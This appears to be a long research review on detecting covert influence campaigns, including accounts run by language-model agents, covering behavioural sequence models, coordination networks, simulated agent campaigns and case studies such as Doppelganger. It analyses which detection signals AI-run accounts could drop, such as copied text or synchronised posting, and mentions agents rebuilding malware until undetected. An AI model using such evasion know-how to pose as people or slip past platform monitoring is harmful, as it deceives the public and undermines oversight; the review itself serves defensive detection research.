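| F1, ordinary users | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| F1, trolls | 90.0% | 14.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 90.2% | 55.0% |

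The score for ordinary users rises while the score for trolls falls sharply, and few of the flags would be right, which can't be seen from the average of 55%. The right-hand column is an illustration, because the false positive rate could differ among users whom the researchers did not match to a troll and because longer histories would give better results.

### Feedback, pauses and strings

*Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) introduced the approach, using 342 Internet Research Agency accounts and 1,981 ordinary users on Twitter. When the researchers grouped accounts by actions alone, trolls appeared in all five groups. They then used IRL to estimate a reward for each of 12 combinations of state and action. A classifier trained on these rewards reached an AUC of 89.1%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen troll scores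 higher than a randomly chosen ordinary user. The rewards suggested that trolls kept posting regardless of how others responded, much like account B.

Ezzeddine and colleagues, in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, trained a neural network on sequences from the same kind of data. It separated troll sequences from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 99% using both actions and feedback, and about 82% using actions alone. The trolls' popularity could explain much of this result, although it looks like strong evidence that they react differently to feedback. The sequence counts imply that trolls received feedback and did nothing in about 88% of their steps, compared with 8% for ordinary users, so the network may have learned that these trolls attracted many retweets and mentions. AI-run accounts with very few followers, such as those Linvill and Warren found, would have few such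 steps.

On whole accounts, Ezzeddine and colleagues' behaviour-based detector reached an AUC of about 91% for the Russian trolls and 80% for accounts from several state campaigns in 2020. Two text-based detectors did better on the 2020 accounts, reaching 97% and 98%. The researchers suspect that text-based detectors rely on the mistakes of non-native speakers, which AI can now correct.

BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization), which Nwala, Flammini and Menczer published in 2023, writes an account's history as a string of symbols, without using rewards. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) gives the example of NASA's Twitter account, which replied, tweeted and retweeted, pausing after each of the first two actions. BLOC writes this sequence as "p.T.r". A second alphabet records the kind of content, such as links or hashtags. Software then splits the strings into two-letter "words"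 and represents each account as a list of word frequencies.

Schneider and colleagues kept three actions and four lengths of pause when they adapted BLOC to Reddit. After ten actions, BLOC's best version scored 89.8%, compared with 90.2% for GAIL and 89.5% for counted policies. The policies do better on shorter histories, but with ten actions, a record of what these trolls did and how long they paused contains nearly all the useful information.

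### Accounts that use language models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of action sequences on accounts that use language models in *TRACE-Bot*. They turned each account's history into a string of original posts, retweets and replies, then compressed it with ordinary file-compression software. Repetitive strings shrink more, so the compressed size measures how repetitive an account's activity is.

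On the real fox8 botnet, these features alone reached an F1 of 87%. On BotSim-24, a set of simulated bots, F1 was 45% and accuracy 55%, little better than guessing. Digital DNA, an older method that also represents actions as strings, dropped from 81% to 49%.

The two results may differ because of how the bots chose their actions. The fox8 accounts apparently followed fixed rules, so the features may have detected a script. The BotSim-24 result is less favourable to transfer, but it comes from a simulation whose designers may have copied human activity closely. Profile data alone identified the same bots with an F1 of 99%, so their profiles were easy to distinguish from human ones. The strings also omit the feedback an account received, so neither result tests detection based on an account's policy, meaning how it chooses actions in response to feedback.

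An AI agent can literally have a policy. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes Chirper.ai, a social network where the software repeatedly has each agent choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying or following. The choices depend heavily on instructions. In the simulations of *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), researchers tried to make agents less active by using stricter prompts and having them reason before acting. New posts fell from 27.7% of actions to 3.0%, while replies rose from 43.8% to 48.2%.

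Another simulation study, *From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026), assigned agents seven behavioural traits. Each trait produced its own mix of actions, and the mixes stayed much the same when the researchers switched to another language model. A detector therefore probably has no single AI policy to learn. Starting threads, the habit that most clearly distinguished the Russian trolls on Reddit, depends on the operator's instructions to the agents.

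Failure to answer replies may carry over better from troll networks to AI-operated accounts. The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied never answered replies. The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview left about one comment per thread, so they must rarely have returned to a discussion. On Moltbook, Li found that only 1.09% of the comment links between agents went both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. The human-run Russian accounts on Reddit also seldom replied to other commenters.

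This recurring trait is the best behavioural evidence for premise 3, but its support is limited. A detector that had learned to look for few replies would miss the accounts in Linvill and Warren's network, which did almost nothing but reply. To catch them, it would need states that record whether someone has just addressed the account. The trait may also have different causes in human and AI-run accounts. Human trolls had messages to spread and little reason to chat, while the AI-run accounts may have ignored replies only because nobody had set them up to read replies.

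### Breaks in an account's habits

A detector can also compare an account with its own past behavior, which requires no examples of the operator's earlier campaigns. COMPA, the system in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), builds a profile of a user's habits and scores each new message by how far it departs from them. For example, if none of a user's 21 past messages was in Spanish, the first Spanish message gets the maximum language score of 1. COMPA combines the scores for several features and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

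This method should work well on stolen accounts, such as the Australian ones in the 2026 Green Cicada network. It would miss accounts that an operator opens for a campaign, because they have no earlier behavior to depart from.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured change across an account's history. In their most successful version, they cut the account's BLOC string at long pauses and compared each session with the next. One of their measures uses compression:

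distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of session *x*, and C(xy) is the size of sessions *x* and *y* compressed together. If each session compresses to 40 bytes alone and the two compress to 44 bytes together, the distance is 0.1, because the second session mostly repeats the first. If they compress to 76 bytes together, the distance is 0.9.

Human accounts usually changed a little from one stretch of activity to the next. Some bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had repurposed them. Classifiers trained on the size of these changes reached an average F1 of 88% across 32 state campaigns (range 71% to 100%) and an F1 of 94% on fox8.

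None of these results tests detection across campaigns. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained and tested within each campaign and found that patterns of change were similar inside a campaign but varied between campaigns. A campaign-agnostic detector needs patterns that hold across campaigns. They also reported the best of ten classifier settings, and many of the ordinary accounts had sparse records. An account with three sessions provides only two distances, so its pattern may look unusual whoever runs it.

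The fox8 bots' actions changed in much the same way as people's, and the clearer difference was in the kinds of content they posted. The human accounts came from datasets assembled between 2017 and 2019, several years before researchers found the botnet, so changes in how people use Twitter could explain part of that difference.

Schneider and colleagues simulated hijacked accounts by generating 100-step histories that began with an ordinary user's policy and then switched to a troll's. When the ordinary part made up 10% of the history, the policy classifier scored 90.1% and the text classifier 88.1%. When it made up half, they scored 86.1% and 86.6%, and the policy results varied much more. The researchers estimated one policy from each complete history, which blends the two users. Estimating separate policies before and after a suspected break would avoid this, but would leave less data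 for each estimate.

Innocent events can cause the same break. Someone who moves abroad may change both active hours and language, and a new parent may start posting at four in the morning. An election can lead a football fan to post about politics for a month. A charity's account changes character when a different volunteer takes over, and handing an account to an openly labelled AI agent could cause a very sharp break. Ariyarathne and colleagues acknowledge that genuine users change over time, but do not measure how often such events would trigger a false alarm.

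The date of a break in an account's pattern of activity can help explain it. Moltbook's shutdown interrupted every agent on the site at once, so a gap on those days is not evidence about any particular account. A change in a single account could have many causes specific to that account. But if several hundred accounts change their habits on the same day and the rest of the site does not, a common operator becomes a much more plausible explanation.

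## Coordination between accounts as a signal

Coordination detectors look for groups of accounts that are more alike than chance would explain. Of the published detectors that Tian and Rizoiu tested on new operators, those that make such comparisons did best. Premise 3 also looks more plausible for coordination than for timing or writing style, since an operator who replaces staff with AI agents still wants many accounts to push one message.

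### Building a coordination network

A researcher first chooses a trace, meaning a kind of action that accounts might share. Examples are posting the same link, reposting the same message, using the same hashtags, posting in the same minute or publishing nearly identical text. Each account then becomes a list of numbers, with one number for every link (or message, or hashtag) in the data. On raw counts, two people would look alike simply because both share front-page news, so researchers usually give rare items more weight. A common version of this weighting, called TF-IDF, is

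weight = times the account shared the link × ln(number of accounts / number of accounts that shared it)

The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σaₖ² × √Σbₖ²)

It is 1 if the weighted lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose four accounts shared these links:

| Account | Popular news story | Link X | Link Y | Link Z |
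|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four accounts shared the news story, so its weight is ln(4/4), or zero. Two accounts shared link X and two shared link Y, so each share of those links counts for ln(4/2), or 0.69. A's list becomes (0, 2.08, 0, 0) and B's becomes (0, 1.39, 1.39, 0), so the cosine between A and B is 0.71. B and C also score 0.71, and every other pair scores 0.

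With a threshold of 0.5, the researcher keeps only the links A–B and B–C, which puts A, B and C in a cluster and leaves D outside it. On the raw counts, D would have scored 0.54 with both A and C and would have joined the cluster. However, A and C have no rare link in common, so the cluster depends entirely on B, who might just be someone who reads two obscure websites.

The method assumes that ordinary users show some individuality in what they do online. The survey *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls this assumption central to detecting inauthentic behaviour.

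### Five traces in six datasets

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, built such networks from about 49 million tweets by 9,663 accounts in state campaigns. For comparison, they used about 13 million tweets by 159,000 ordinary users who used the same hashtags in the same periods. They built one network for each of five traces, and a fused network that links two accounts if any of the five networks links them. The table gives the share of campaign accounts each network captured.

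| Origin | Same links | Same retweets | Same hashtag sequence | Fast retweets | Similar text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE | 89% | 76% | 70% | 11% | 81% | 96% |
| Cuba | 44% | 94% | 82% | 71% | 73% | 97% |
| Iran | 61% | 62% | 25% | 22% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 94% | 59% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 97% |
| China | 77% | 58% | 17% | 12% | 32% | 84% |
| Venezuela | 91% | 85% | 38% | 61% | 77% | 96% |

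No single trace works for every campaign, and a trace missing from one campaign can be common in the next. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Chinese and Iranian campaigns disclosed in 2019 showed little or no rapid link-sharing beyond the baseline, while later ones from the same two countries showed about as much as a Russian campaign from 2018. Luceri and colleagues tried using synchronised posting times but left them out because they did little to identify campaign accounts.

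The network also contains ordinary users, so detection has to separate the trolls from them. Earlier studies did this by keeping only the strongest links. With the settings from those studies, Luceri and colleagues got an average AUC between 0.47 and 0.61 depending on the trace, which is close to guessing. Tuning the settings raised it only to between 0.52 and 0.72. They got better results by keeping accounts that resemble many others, even weakly, which they identified with eigenvector centrality. This measure gives an account a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. On the fused network, it reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76.

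This approach needs no labelled trolls, so a researcher can run it on a campaign by an unknown operator. Only the threshold has to carry over from earlier campaigns. Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on each account's position in the fused network, and precision rose to 0.96. But the accounts in the test set were already in the network when the researchers computed those positions, so that figure applies to finding more members of known campaigns.

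The short records of the hashtag-matched controls may have made detection easier here too. The campaign accounts averaged about 5,100 tweets each, and the ordinary users about 80. Accounts with more tweets have far more chances to match another account, and in the text network one pair of similar tweets is enough to link two accounts. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in how often they post, but it isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much of the result comes from this.

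### The same message in the same minute

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, matched their ordinary users to the campaign accounts by level of activity, which deals with much of that problem. ("Astroturfing" means passing off an organised campaign as a grassroots one.) They collected 46 campaigns, nearly all from Twitter's archive, and concentrated on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same original message within one minute of each other, or if both retweeted the same message within one minute of each other on at least ten occasions. They counted an account as detected if it had at least one link.

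The rule detected an average of 74% of a campaign's accounts. Unlike the 94% from Saeed and colleagues, this average weights each campaign equally, so a few huge campaigns cannot dominate it. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, the rule flagged more than 80% of the accounts and about 1% of the comparison users.

Twitter's selection of campaigns cannot explain all of this, because one of the 46 campaigns showed the same kind of coordination but did not come from Twitter. South Korea's secret service ran that campaign, and the account names came from agents' laptops.

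The proposed explanation matters more for AI than the detection rate does. Campaign organisers hire people who may not care about the cause and are expensive to monitor. These workers save effort by pasting the same message into several accounts, often with software that can post from all of them at once. The campaigns were also busiest during office hours and quieter on days off, as expected of paid staff.

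If copying comes from bored employees, it should disappear when language models replace them, because a model can reword a message a thousand times at very little cost. But Schoch and colleagues also argue that coordinating messages is inherent to any information campaign. Premise 3 holds only if that broader claim is true and the coordination remains visible even when nobody takes shortcuts such as copying.

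### Fans, activists and token buyers

People can post alike without any plan because they share opinions, interests or identities, or because they follow the same trends and memes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes coordinated behaviour, which means exceptional similarity, from coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour. In its data on the 2019 British election, accounts count as coordinated if they are connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. Every dataset has a top 1%, so a rule like this will always label some accounts as coordinated.

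Schoch and colleagues tested this objection on the German hashtag #allesindenArm, a campaign they judged to be genuine, in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants posted the same message at the same time about as rarely as random users did. This result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy because the campaign consisted of personal messages. The same test would probably flag an advocacy group that asks its members to post a ready-made text at noon.

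Choosing the right trace also reduces false alarms. Direct retweets of other campaign members produced the most false alarms, since anyone might independently share an interesting post. Two strangers are much less likely to write the same original sentence in the same minute, and even less likely to do so repeatedly.

AI agents can also look coordinated for innocent reasons. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the agent site Moltbook for signs that one operator controlled several agents, and found at least one sign in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). The signs were identical posts, overlapping hours of activity, numbered variants of one name, and agents that replied to themselves. In the largest case, one message appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. That message was a command for creating a crypto token. If anyone who wanted the token had to post the same command, many of the 136 may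 have been unrelated.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, because a similarity network contains no information about who is behind an account. A real campaign may also draw in real people. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* points out that operations use online crowds, so investigators see a mixture of orchestrated and spontaneous activity. Investigators who find a cluster therefore have reason to look for separate evidence of false identities, but the cluster alone is a poor reason to suspend everyone in it.

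### When each account writes its own text

Copied text and synchronized posting have become less reliable signs of coordination. Ariyarathne and colleagues cite studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities. Language models make both easier. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured what a detector can still find.

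The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. A Telegram channel broadcasts to subscribers, so it is closer to a small news outlet than to a personal account. The researchers then inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, written by a language model, into two-week stretches of the real data. Each campaign channel had ten ordinary posts a day in a style borrowed from a real channel, plus either one or four daily posts that pushed a fictional story. The researchers therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. None of the invented posts appeared on Telegram.

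They tried 20 kinds of campaign, with three versions of each. The scores are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Trace | Campaign leaves the trace | Campaign does not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting in unison | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Shared links | 1.00 (links included) | uninformative (no links) |
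| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vaguely worded post a day) |

The first three traces disappear as soon as the campaign stops producing them, but similarity of meaning between posts lasts much longer. The detector measures this similarity by computing text embeddings and counting pairs of posts whose embeddings are nearly parallel. It found every campaign that promoted its story four times a day, including those that wrote half their posts in Russian and half in English.

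An AUC of 0.94 also sounds good, but for the campaigns with one post a day it hides a practical failure. Among the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious, at most one on average belonged to the campaign. The scoring rule shows why. For channels *i* and *j*,

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by *i* × posts by *j*)

and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose that each campaign post matches one campaign post on every other campaign channel, and that nothing else matches. A channel with four campaign posts among 14 a day then has ties of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of about 1.4. With one campaign post among 11, the ties fall to 0.09 and the score to about 0.45.

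In one week of the real data, the median ordinary channel scored 0.14, and about one in ten scored above 0.44. On this rough calculation, the more active campaigns score well above the ordinary channels, while the quiet ones score about the same as the most repetitive tenth of them. Almost 20 ordinary channels could therefore score about as high as the ten from the campaign. The tie is the share of a channel's output that goes to the campaign, so the signal weakens as that share shrinks.

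### Agents with a common goal

*TeleTwin* specified in advance what its campaign channels would post and when, whereas *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) left those decisions to the agents. It simulated a small social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. Half of the ordinary agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against. The campaign agents were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. In one version they knew only this goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met periodically to propose strategies, which another agent combined into a ranked list. Each version was run three times, for 50 rounds each time.

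| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts that went to campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Comments that went to campaign agents | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |

The agents given only a shared goal had no list of allies and no instruction to help each other, yet 82% of their reposts were of other campaign agents' messages. This shows that mutual amplification can arise from a shared goal alone. Knowing their teammates made the agents amplify each other even more, and joint strategy sessions added little to that. During those sessions, one agent proposed that each member stress a different aspect of the story to reduce redundancy, but the posts in the version with strategy sessions were still slightly more alike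 than in the others.

The gap between the campaign agents and the ordinary ones probably looks larger than it should. The campaign agents could find each other by their secret hashtag, and each agent saw up to 100 recommended posts per round in a network of only 50 agents. On a platform with millions of users, agents that know only their goal might never meet. The ordinary agents came from two opposing camps of 20, so 400 of their 780 possible pairs would be opponents. If the baseline averages over all pairs, it understates how alike two supporters of the same candidate would be, and a detector has to distinguish the campaign from those supporters. The agents acted in rounds, so the simulation provides little evidence about schedules.

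*IO Factory* uses a similar set-up at a much larger scale. Its main runs have 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts, which receive private guidance from a hidden manager. The researchers ran each of two scenarios 13 times and paired every run with an otherwise identical one without the campaign. They also ran a trial with 100,000 civilians to show that the software could handle that many. Opinions moved in the campaign's direction by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale.

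The campaign accounts had a coordinated-posting score of 1.000 in both scenarios, with a standard deviation of zero. This is weak evidence for premise 3, because the score comes only from runs that included the campaign, and there is no matching figure for the simulated civilians alone. A measure that never varies may be at its ceiling, and the civilians might reach it too. *IO Factory* measures influence and did not test whether anyone could pick out the campaign accounts.

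*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o mini, placed among 1,907 real Reddit users in six news forums. The researchers gave the bots human-like profiles and activity levels, and instructed them to spread disinformation while joining in ordinary discussions. One text-based detector was right 50.8% of the time. The best method based on profile data reached 77.5%, and the best method that also used the network of replies reached 89.9%.

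Qiao and colleagues largely attribute the last figure, which appears to favour network methods, to how they built the dataset. They collected the human posts before creating the bots, so the bots could reply to people but could never receive replies from them. A detector could use that difference to identify bots. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, the scores fell at first, then recovered once they had reversed more than half, because the network had become lopsided in another way. Replies also differ from similarity between accounts. Two bots in the same campaign might never reply to each other or to the same person, so *BotSim* offers little evidence about coordination itself.

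The simulations suggest that identical wording, shared links and simultaneous posting depend on how an operator works and can disappear. Similarity of message is harder to eliminate, and overlap in what the accounts amplify may be too. Mutual amplification depends on whether the accounts can find each other and whether their instructions allow them to react. Accounts in the fox8 botnet did follow, answer and retweet one another. Yang and Menczer report that these coordination patterns could expose the accounts when text classifiers could not.

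### How much correlation a shared goal leaves

There is an argument that coordination must always leave some trace. If accounts serve a common goal, the goal affects what each of them does, so their actions must be correlated. Accounts with no correlation would be useless to the operator. Rewording and separate schedules can change where the correlation appears but cannot remove it.

This reasoning is nearly right, but it requires the goal to have an observable effect, for example because the operator pushes a subject on some days and drops it on others. It is harder to establish whether the correlation is large enough to use.

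Suppose that a campaign pushes a subject on half of all days. On those days each of its accounts posts about the subject with a probability of 20%, and on other days with a probability of 10%. Each account decides separately. The correlation between any two accounts is then

correlation = [(0.20 − 0.10)² / 4] / (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.02

where 0.15 is the average probability of posting. To tell a correlation of 0.02 from zero with reasonable confidence, an analyst who had only one pair of accounts would need about 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years.

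With 100 accounts, the same behaviour is easy to see. On an ordinary day about 10 of them post about the subject, give or take 3, and on a campaign day about 20 do, so a few weeks of data would be plenty. This is the best argument for detection, and it fits Luceri and colleagues' finding that many weak similarities identify campaign accounts better than a few strong ones. But the analyst has to know which 100 accounts to combine. Finding them among millions means comparing an enormous number of pairs, some of which will match by chance.

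More data reduces the effect of luck. The larger problem is that ordinary people's behavior can also have a common cause. A hundred sincere supporters of a candidate might go from 10 posts a day to 20 whenever the candidate is in the news, which would produce exactly the same numbers as the campaign. No amount of data about how much the accounts agree can separate the two groups, because both really do agree.

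In *TeleTwin*, for example, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the hardest campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the 195 ordinary channels, or about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of the ordinary channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are very small, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that channels relaying the same news agencies or echoing the same governments publish similar things.

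A campaign becomes harder to isolate as it succeeds. In a fully simulated version of the experiment, ordinary channels that saw the campaign's posts began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector then wrongly flagged some of them. He et al. describe a related difficulty, in which individual messages look organic and the influence appears only as a shift in the overall distribution of opinion. When they added 80 agents to a simulated debate about capitalism, the share of opinions against it rose by 33.2%. An analyst who noticed such a shift would have reason to suspect a campaign but would still not know which accounts were responsible.

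A detector can tell a shared goal from a shared opinion only through events that would affect one and not the other. Private instructions become more likely if 100 accounts turn to an obscure subject on the same morning and nothing in the news explains it, or if accounts consistently promote each other when nobody else has heard of them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history, the direction of influence and changes in network position over time. These ideas are sensible, but the simulations have not shown how well any of them works. For now, the shared-goal argument supports premise 3 only in a weak form, that AI-run accounts in a campaign should leave some correlation but that the correlation may not identify them.

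### Simulated agents and real operators

The fully simulated version of *TeleTwin* also gives the clearest evidence that coordination can fail as a signal. Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced 100 of the real channels with agents that imitated them, then added campaigns. The meaning-based detector had easily found campaigns of this kind in the real data, but here it did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

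The campaign channels published more ordinary posts in this version, which diluted the signal, but the researchers attributed most of the failure to the background of ordinary channels. The median ordinary channel had a similarity score of 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the real figure of 0.14. A single language model simulated all the characters, and they reacted to the same news in much the same way. They forwarded the same items too often and wrote about twice as much about the wars as the real channels did. A simple classifier could tell their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

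Orlando and colleagues' simulation also relied on a single model, as did the main runs of *IO Factory*. If the simulated people are too much alike, a detector will look worse than it would on a real platform. If the simulated campaign agents are too much alike, because they share a model and almost the same instructions, the simulation will overstate how well the detector would work against an operator who uses several models and gives each account a different persona. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

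A single simulation can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often the behaviour happens or how large its effect would be. Orlando and colleagues, for example, showed that simulated agents can start to amplify each other without a human telling them to. Inserting model-written campaigns into real data, as *TeleTwin* also did, removes the artificial crowd, but the researchers still invent the campaign, giving it new channels, a fixed number of posts a day and no reaction to being caught. Real operators often use old accounts, build them up over months and change their methods.

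Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that as more people write or polish their posts with language models, real conversation could lose some of the variety that now makes campaigns stand out. A threshold that works on Telegram in 2025 might then flag far more ordinary channels a few years later, even if the campaigns had not changed.

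## What operators change between campaigns and what it costs them

The invented campaigns in *TeleTwin* kept the same habits no matter how often the detector caught them. A real operator who loses accounts can change whatever gave them away, but according to premise 4, doing so usually hurts the operator more than it helps. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because they would have to watch an operator learn about a detector and decide how to respond. Instead, they have takedown reports, press investigations and the records of companies that provide AI models, most of which describe what an operator changed but not why.

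### The cost inequality

An operator who drops a trait gains if the accounts then survive longer, and loses if they reach fewer people or take more work to run. Suppose that a platform removes an account after T₀ days on average if it has the trait and after T₁ days if it does not, and that replacing it costs R. Dropping the trait pays only if

R × (1/T₀ − 1/T₁) > r × v + c

The left side is the daily saving on replacements. R covers the price of an account, the work of making it look used and the value of any followers lost with it. On the right, v is the daily value of an account's activity to the operator, r is the share of that value the operator loses by dropping the trait, and c is the added labour per day. Premise 4 is that the right side is larger for most of the traits a detector relies on.

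In an invented example, an operator posts the same message from every account. Accounts last 30 days with this habit and 60 days without it. Each account's activity is worth $2 a day, and giving up the habit reduces that value by 10%. Rewording the messages for one account takes human staff ten minutes a day, which costs $1.50 at $9 an hour, while an AI system does it for five cents.

| Per account | Human staff | AI system | AI system, cheap accounts |
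|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a replacement | $60 | $60 | $12 |
| Daily saving on replacements | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Daily loss of influence | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Daily added labour | $1.50 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Worth dropping the habit? | No | Yes | No |

AI removes almost all the labour from writing, so premise 4 looks weakest for wording, translation errors and thin biographies. But AI can also make accounts easier to replace, for example by filling in their profiles, and an easily replaced account is hardly worth protecting. An operator with a large following to lose should therefore become more careful, while one who uses throwaway accounts may carry on as before.

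AI reduces lost influence less than it reduces the other terms. If a trait is essential to the campaign's purpose, such as many accounts boosting one, r is close to 1 and giving up the trait defeats that purpose. An operator could recover some lost reach by spreading the work over more accounts, so this protection also depends on the price of accounts.

Saeed and colleagues' argument that a mixture of features is hard to evade is a claim about T₁. If the remaining features still catch the accounts, dropping one trait barely extends their survival, and the operator's effort is wasted. The operator also has to find out which trait to drop, and AI may speed that up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that,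 at least in theory, "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders".

The analogy with social media is loose, because a malware developer can often learn quickly whether a security product detects a file. A platform's classifier is private, and a suspension may come weeks after the behaviour that caused it, with no useful explanation. None of the influence campaigns discussed below is known to have automated this cycle, and the simulated agents that learned to amplify each other were not trying to evade a detector.

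### Doppelganger stops and returns

In late January 2026, Doppelganger's daily activity on Facebook and Instagram suddenly stopped. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operation came back in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it returned to its usual audiences in France and Germany but no longer targeted Israel.

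Meta does not explain the pause. The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs Disinfo Campaign to Aid Orbán's Re-Election Bid* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Kremlin had approved a plan for the Hungarian election drafted by the Social Design Agency (SDA). Meta attributed Doppelganger to SDA, a Russian company, in 2022. A month without ads would fit a contractor preparing for a new assignment. If so, the change of country and topic had nothing to do with detection, and it cost the operator nothing in the sense of the inequality, because the assignment was to cover the new topic.

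Meta reports that its systems typically block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, yet, surprisingly, the operators kept flooding the platform with similar ones. Throwaway accounts may partly explain why (see the last column of the table).

The organisations behind Doppelganger experimented outside that campaign. One SDA network of 21 accounts and Pages posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine and had about 1,300 followers. Autonomous Non-Profit Organization (ANO) Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, ran a network of 51 accounts and Pages aimed at Armenia's election and another of 144 accounts, Pages and Groups aimed at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. Apart from similar redirects, the clearest link to the original campaign is a contractor that worked for both Doppelganger and a recent Dialog network.

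Operators can also drop a habit and later return to it, as happened with redirects. Since late 2024 Doppelganger's mass-produced ads had carried no links to outside websites. The SDA offshoot went back to complex redirects and to geofencing, which shows a page only to visitors from chosen places. Meta had seen both in 2023 and 2024, but a defender who trained a detector only on the latest ads would have had no examples of either. Detectors get worse as their training data ages, so defenders need new examples, but the return of these techniques is a reason to keep the old ones too.

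Meta argues that constant pressure forces operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality and reach of their campaigns. That would support premise 4, but the published figures do not show such a decline. Doppelganger's mass advertising built no audience, whereas the Armenian network had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. The offshoots also put more effort into brands and personas. Pressure may well have made the work more expensive, but Meta does not give costs and has an interest in believing that its defences work.

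Meta uses automated detection based on behaviour, but it also builds defences against specific campaigns to stop the same operators from returning. So even a company with far better data than any outside researcher doesn't rely on general detection alone. Meta doesn't publish how many accounts each kind of defence catches, so outsiders can't compare them directly.

### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

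Doppelganger's operators may not have used AI to run accounts. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported in September 2026 are more relevant to whether detection transfers to AI-run accounts, because they all used agents built on Chinese open models. The Iranian and Chinese states backed some of these campaigns, and two Israeli companies ran others. US officials and security researchers, most of them anonymous, described the campaigns as crude.

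The fuller text of the article, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes an Iranian network whose agents posed as Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians and spread memes against the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed it. Meta's report describes an Iranian network with the same kind of personas and tagging, and about 79,400 followers on Instagram. These are almost certainly the same accounts, but Meta did not mention agents in this case. It counted only 35 accounts and wrote that *some* of the content was AI-generated.

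Both descriptions could be accurate, since Meta could see the accounts and their posts, while US intelligence may have known what software was running them. People may also have managed the main accounts while agents did the routine work, in which case calling the whole network AI-created would be an overstatement. Until someone publishes more, the network is a weak example of covert AI-operated accounts, even though it is the best known.

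The 31 Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,560 followers each, far more than the fox8 bots or the accounts Linvill and Warren studied. A detector that had learned from those botnets to associate AI-run accounts with very few followers would have searched among the wrong accounts. The operators also had more to lose, so they connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. Meta still found them through an internal investigation, but it does not disclose which signal led to them.

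The Israeli case concerns IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts replied to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

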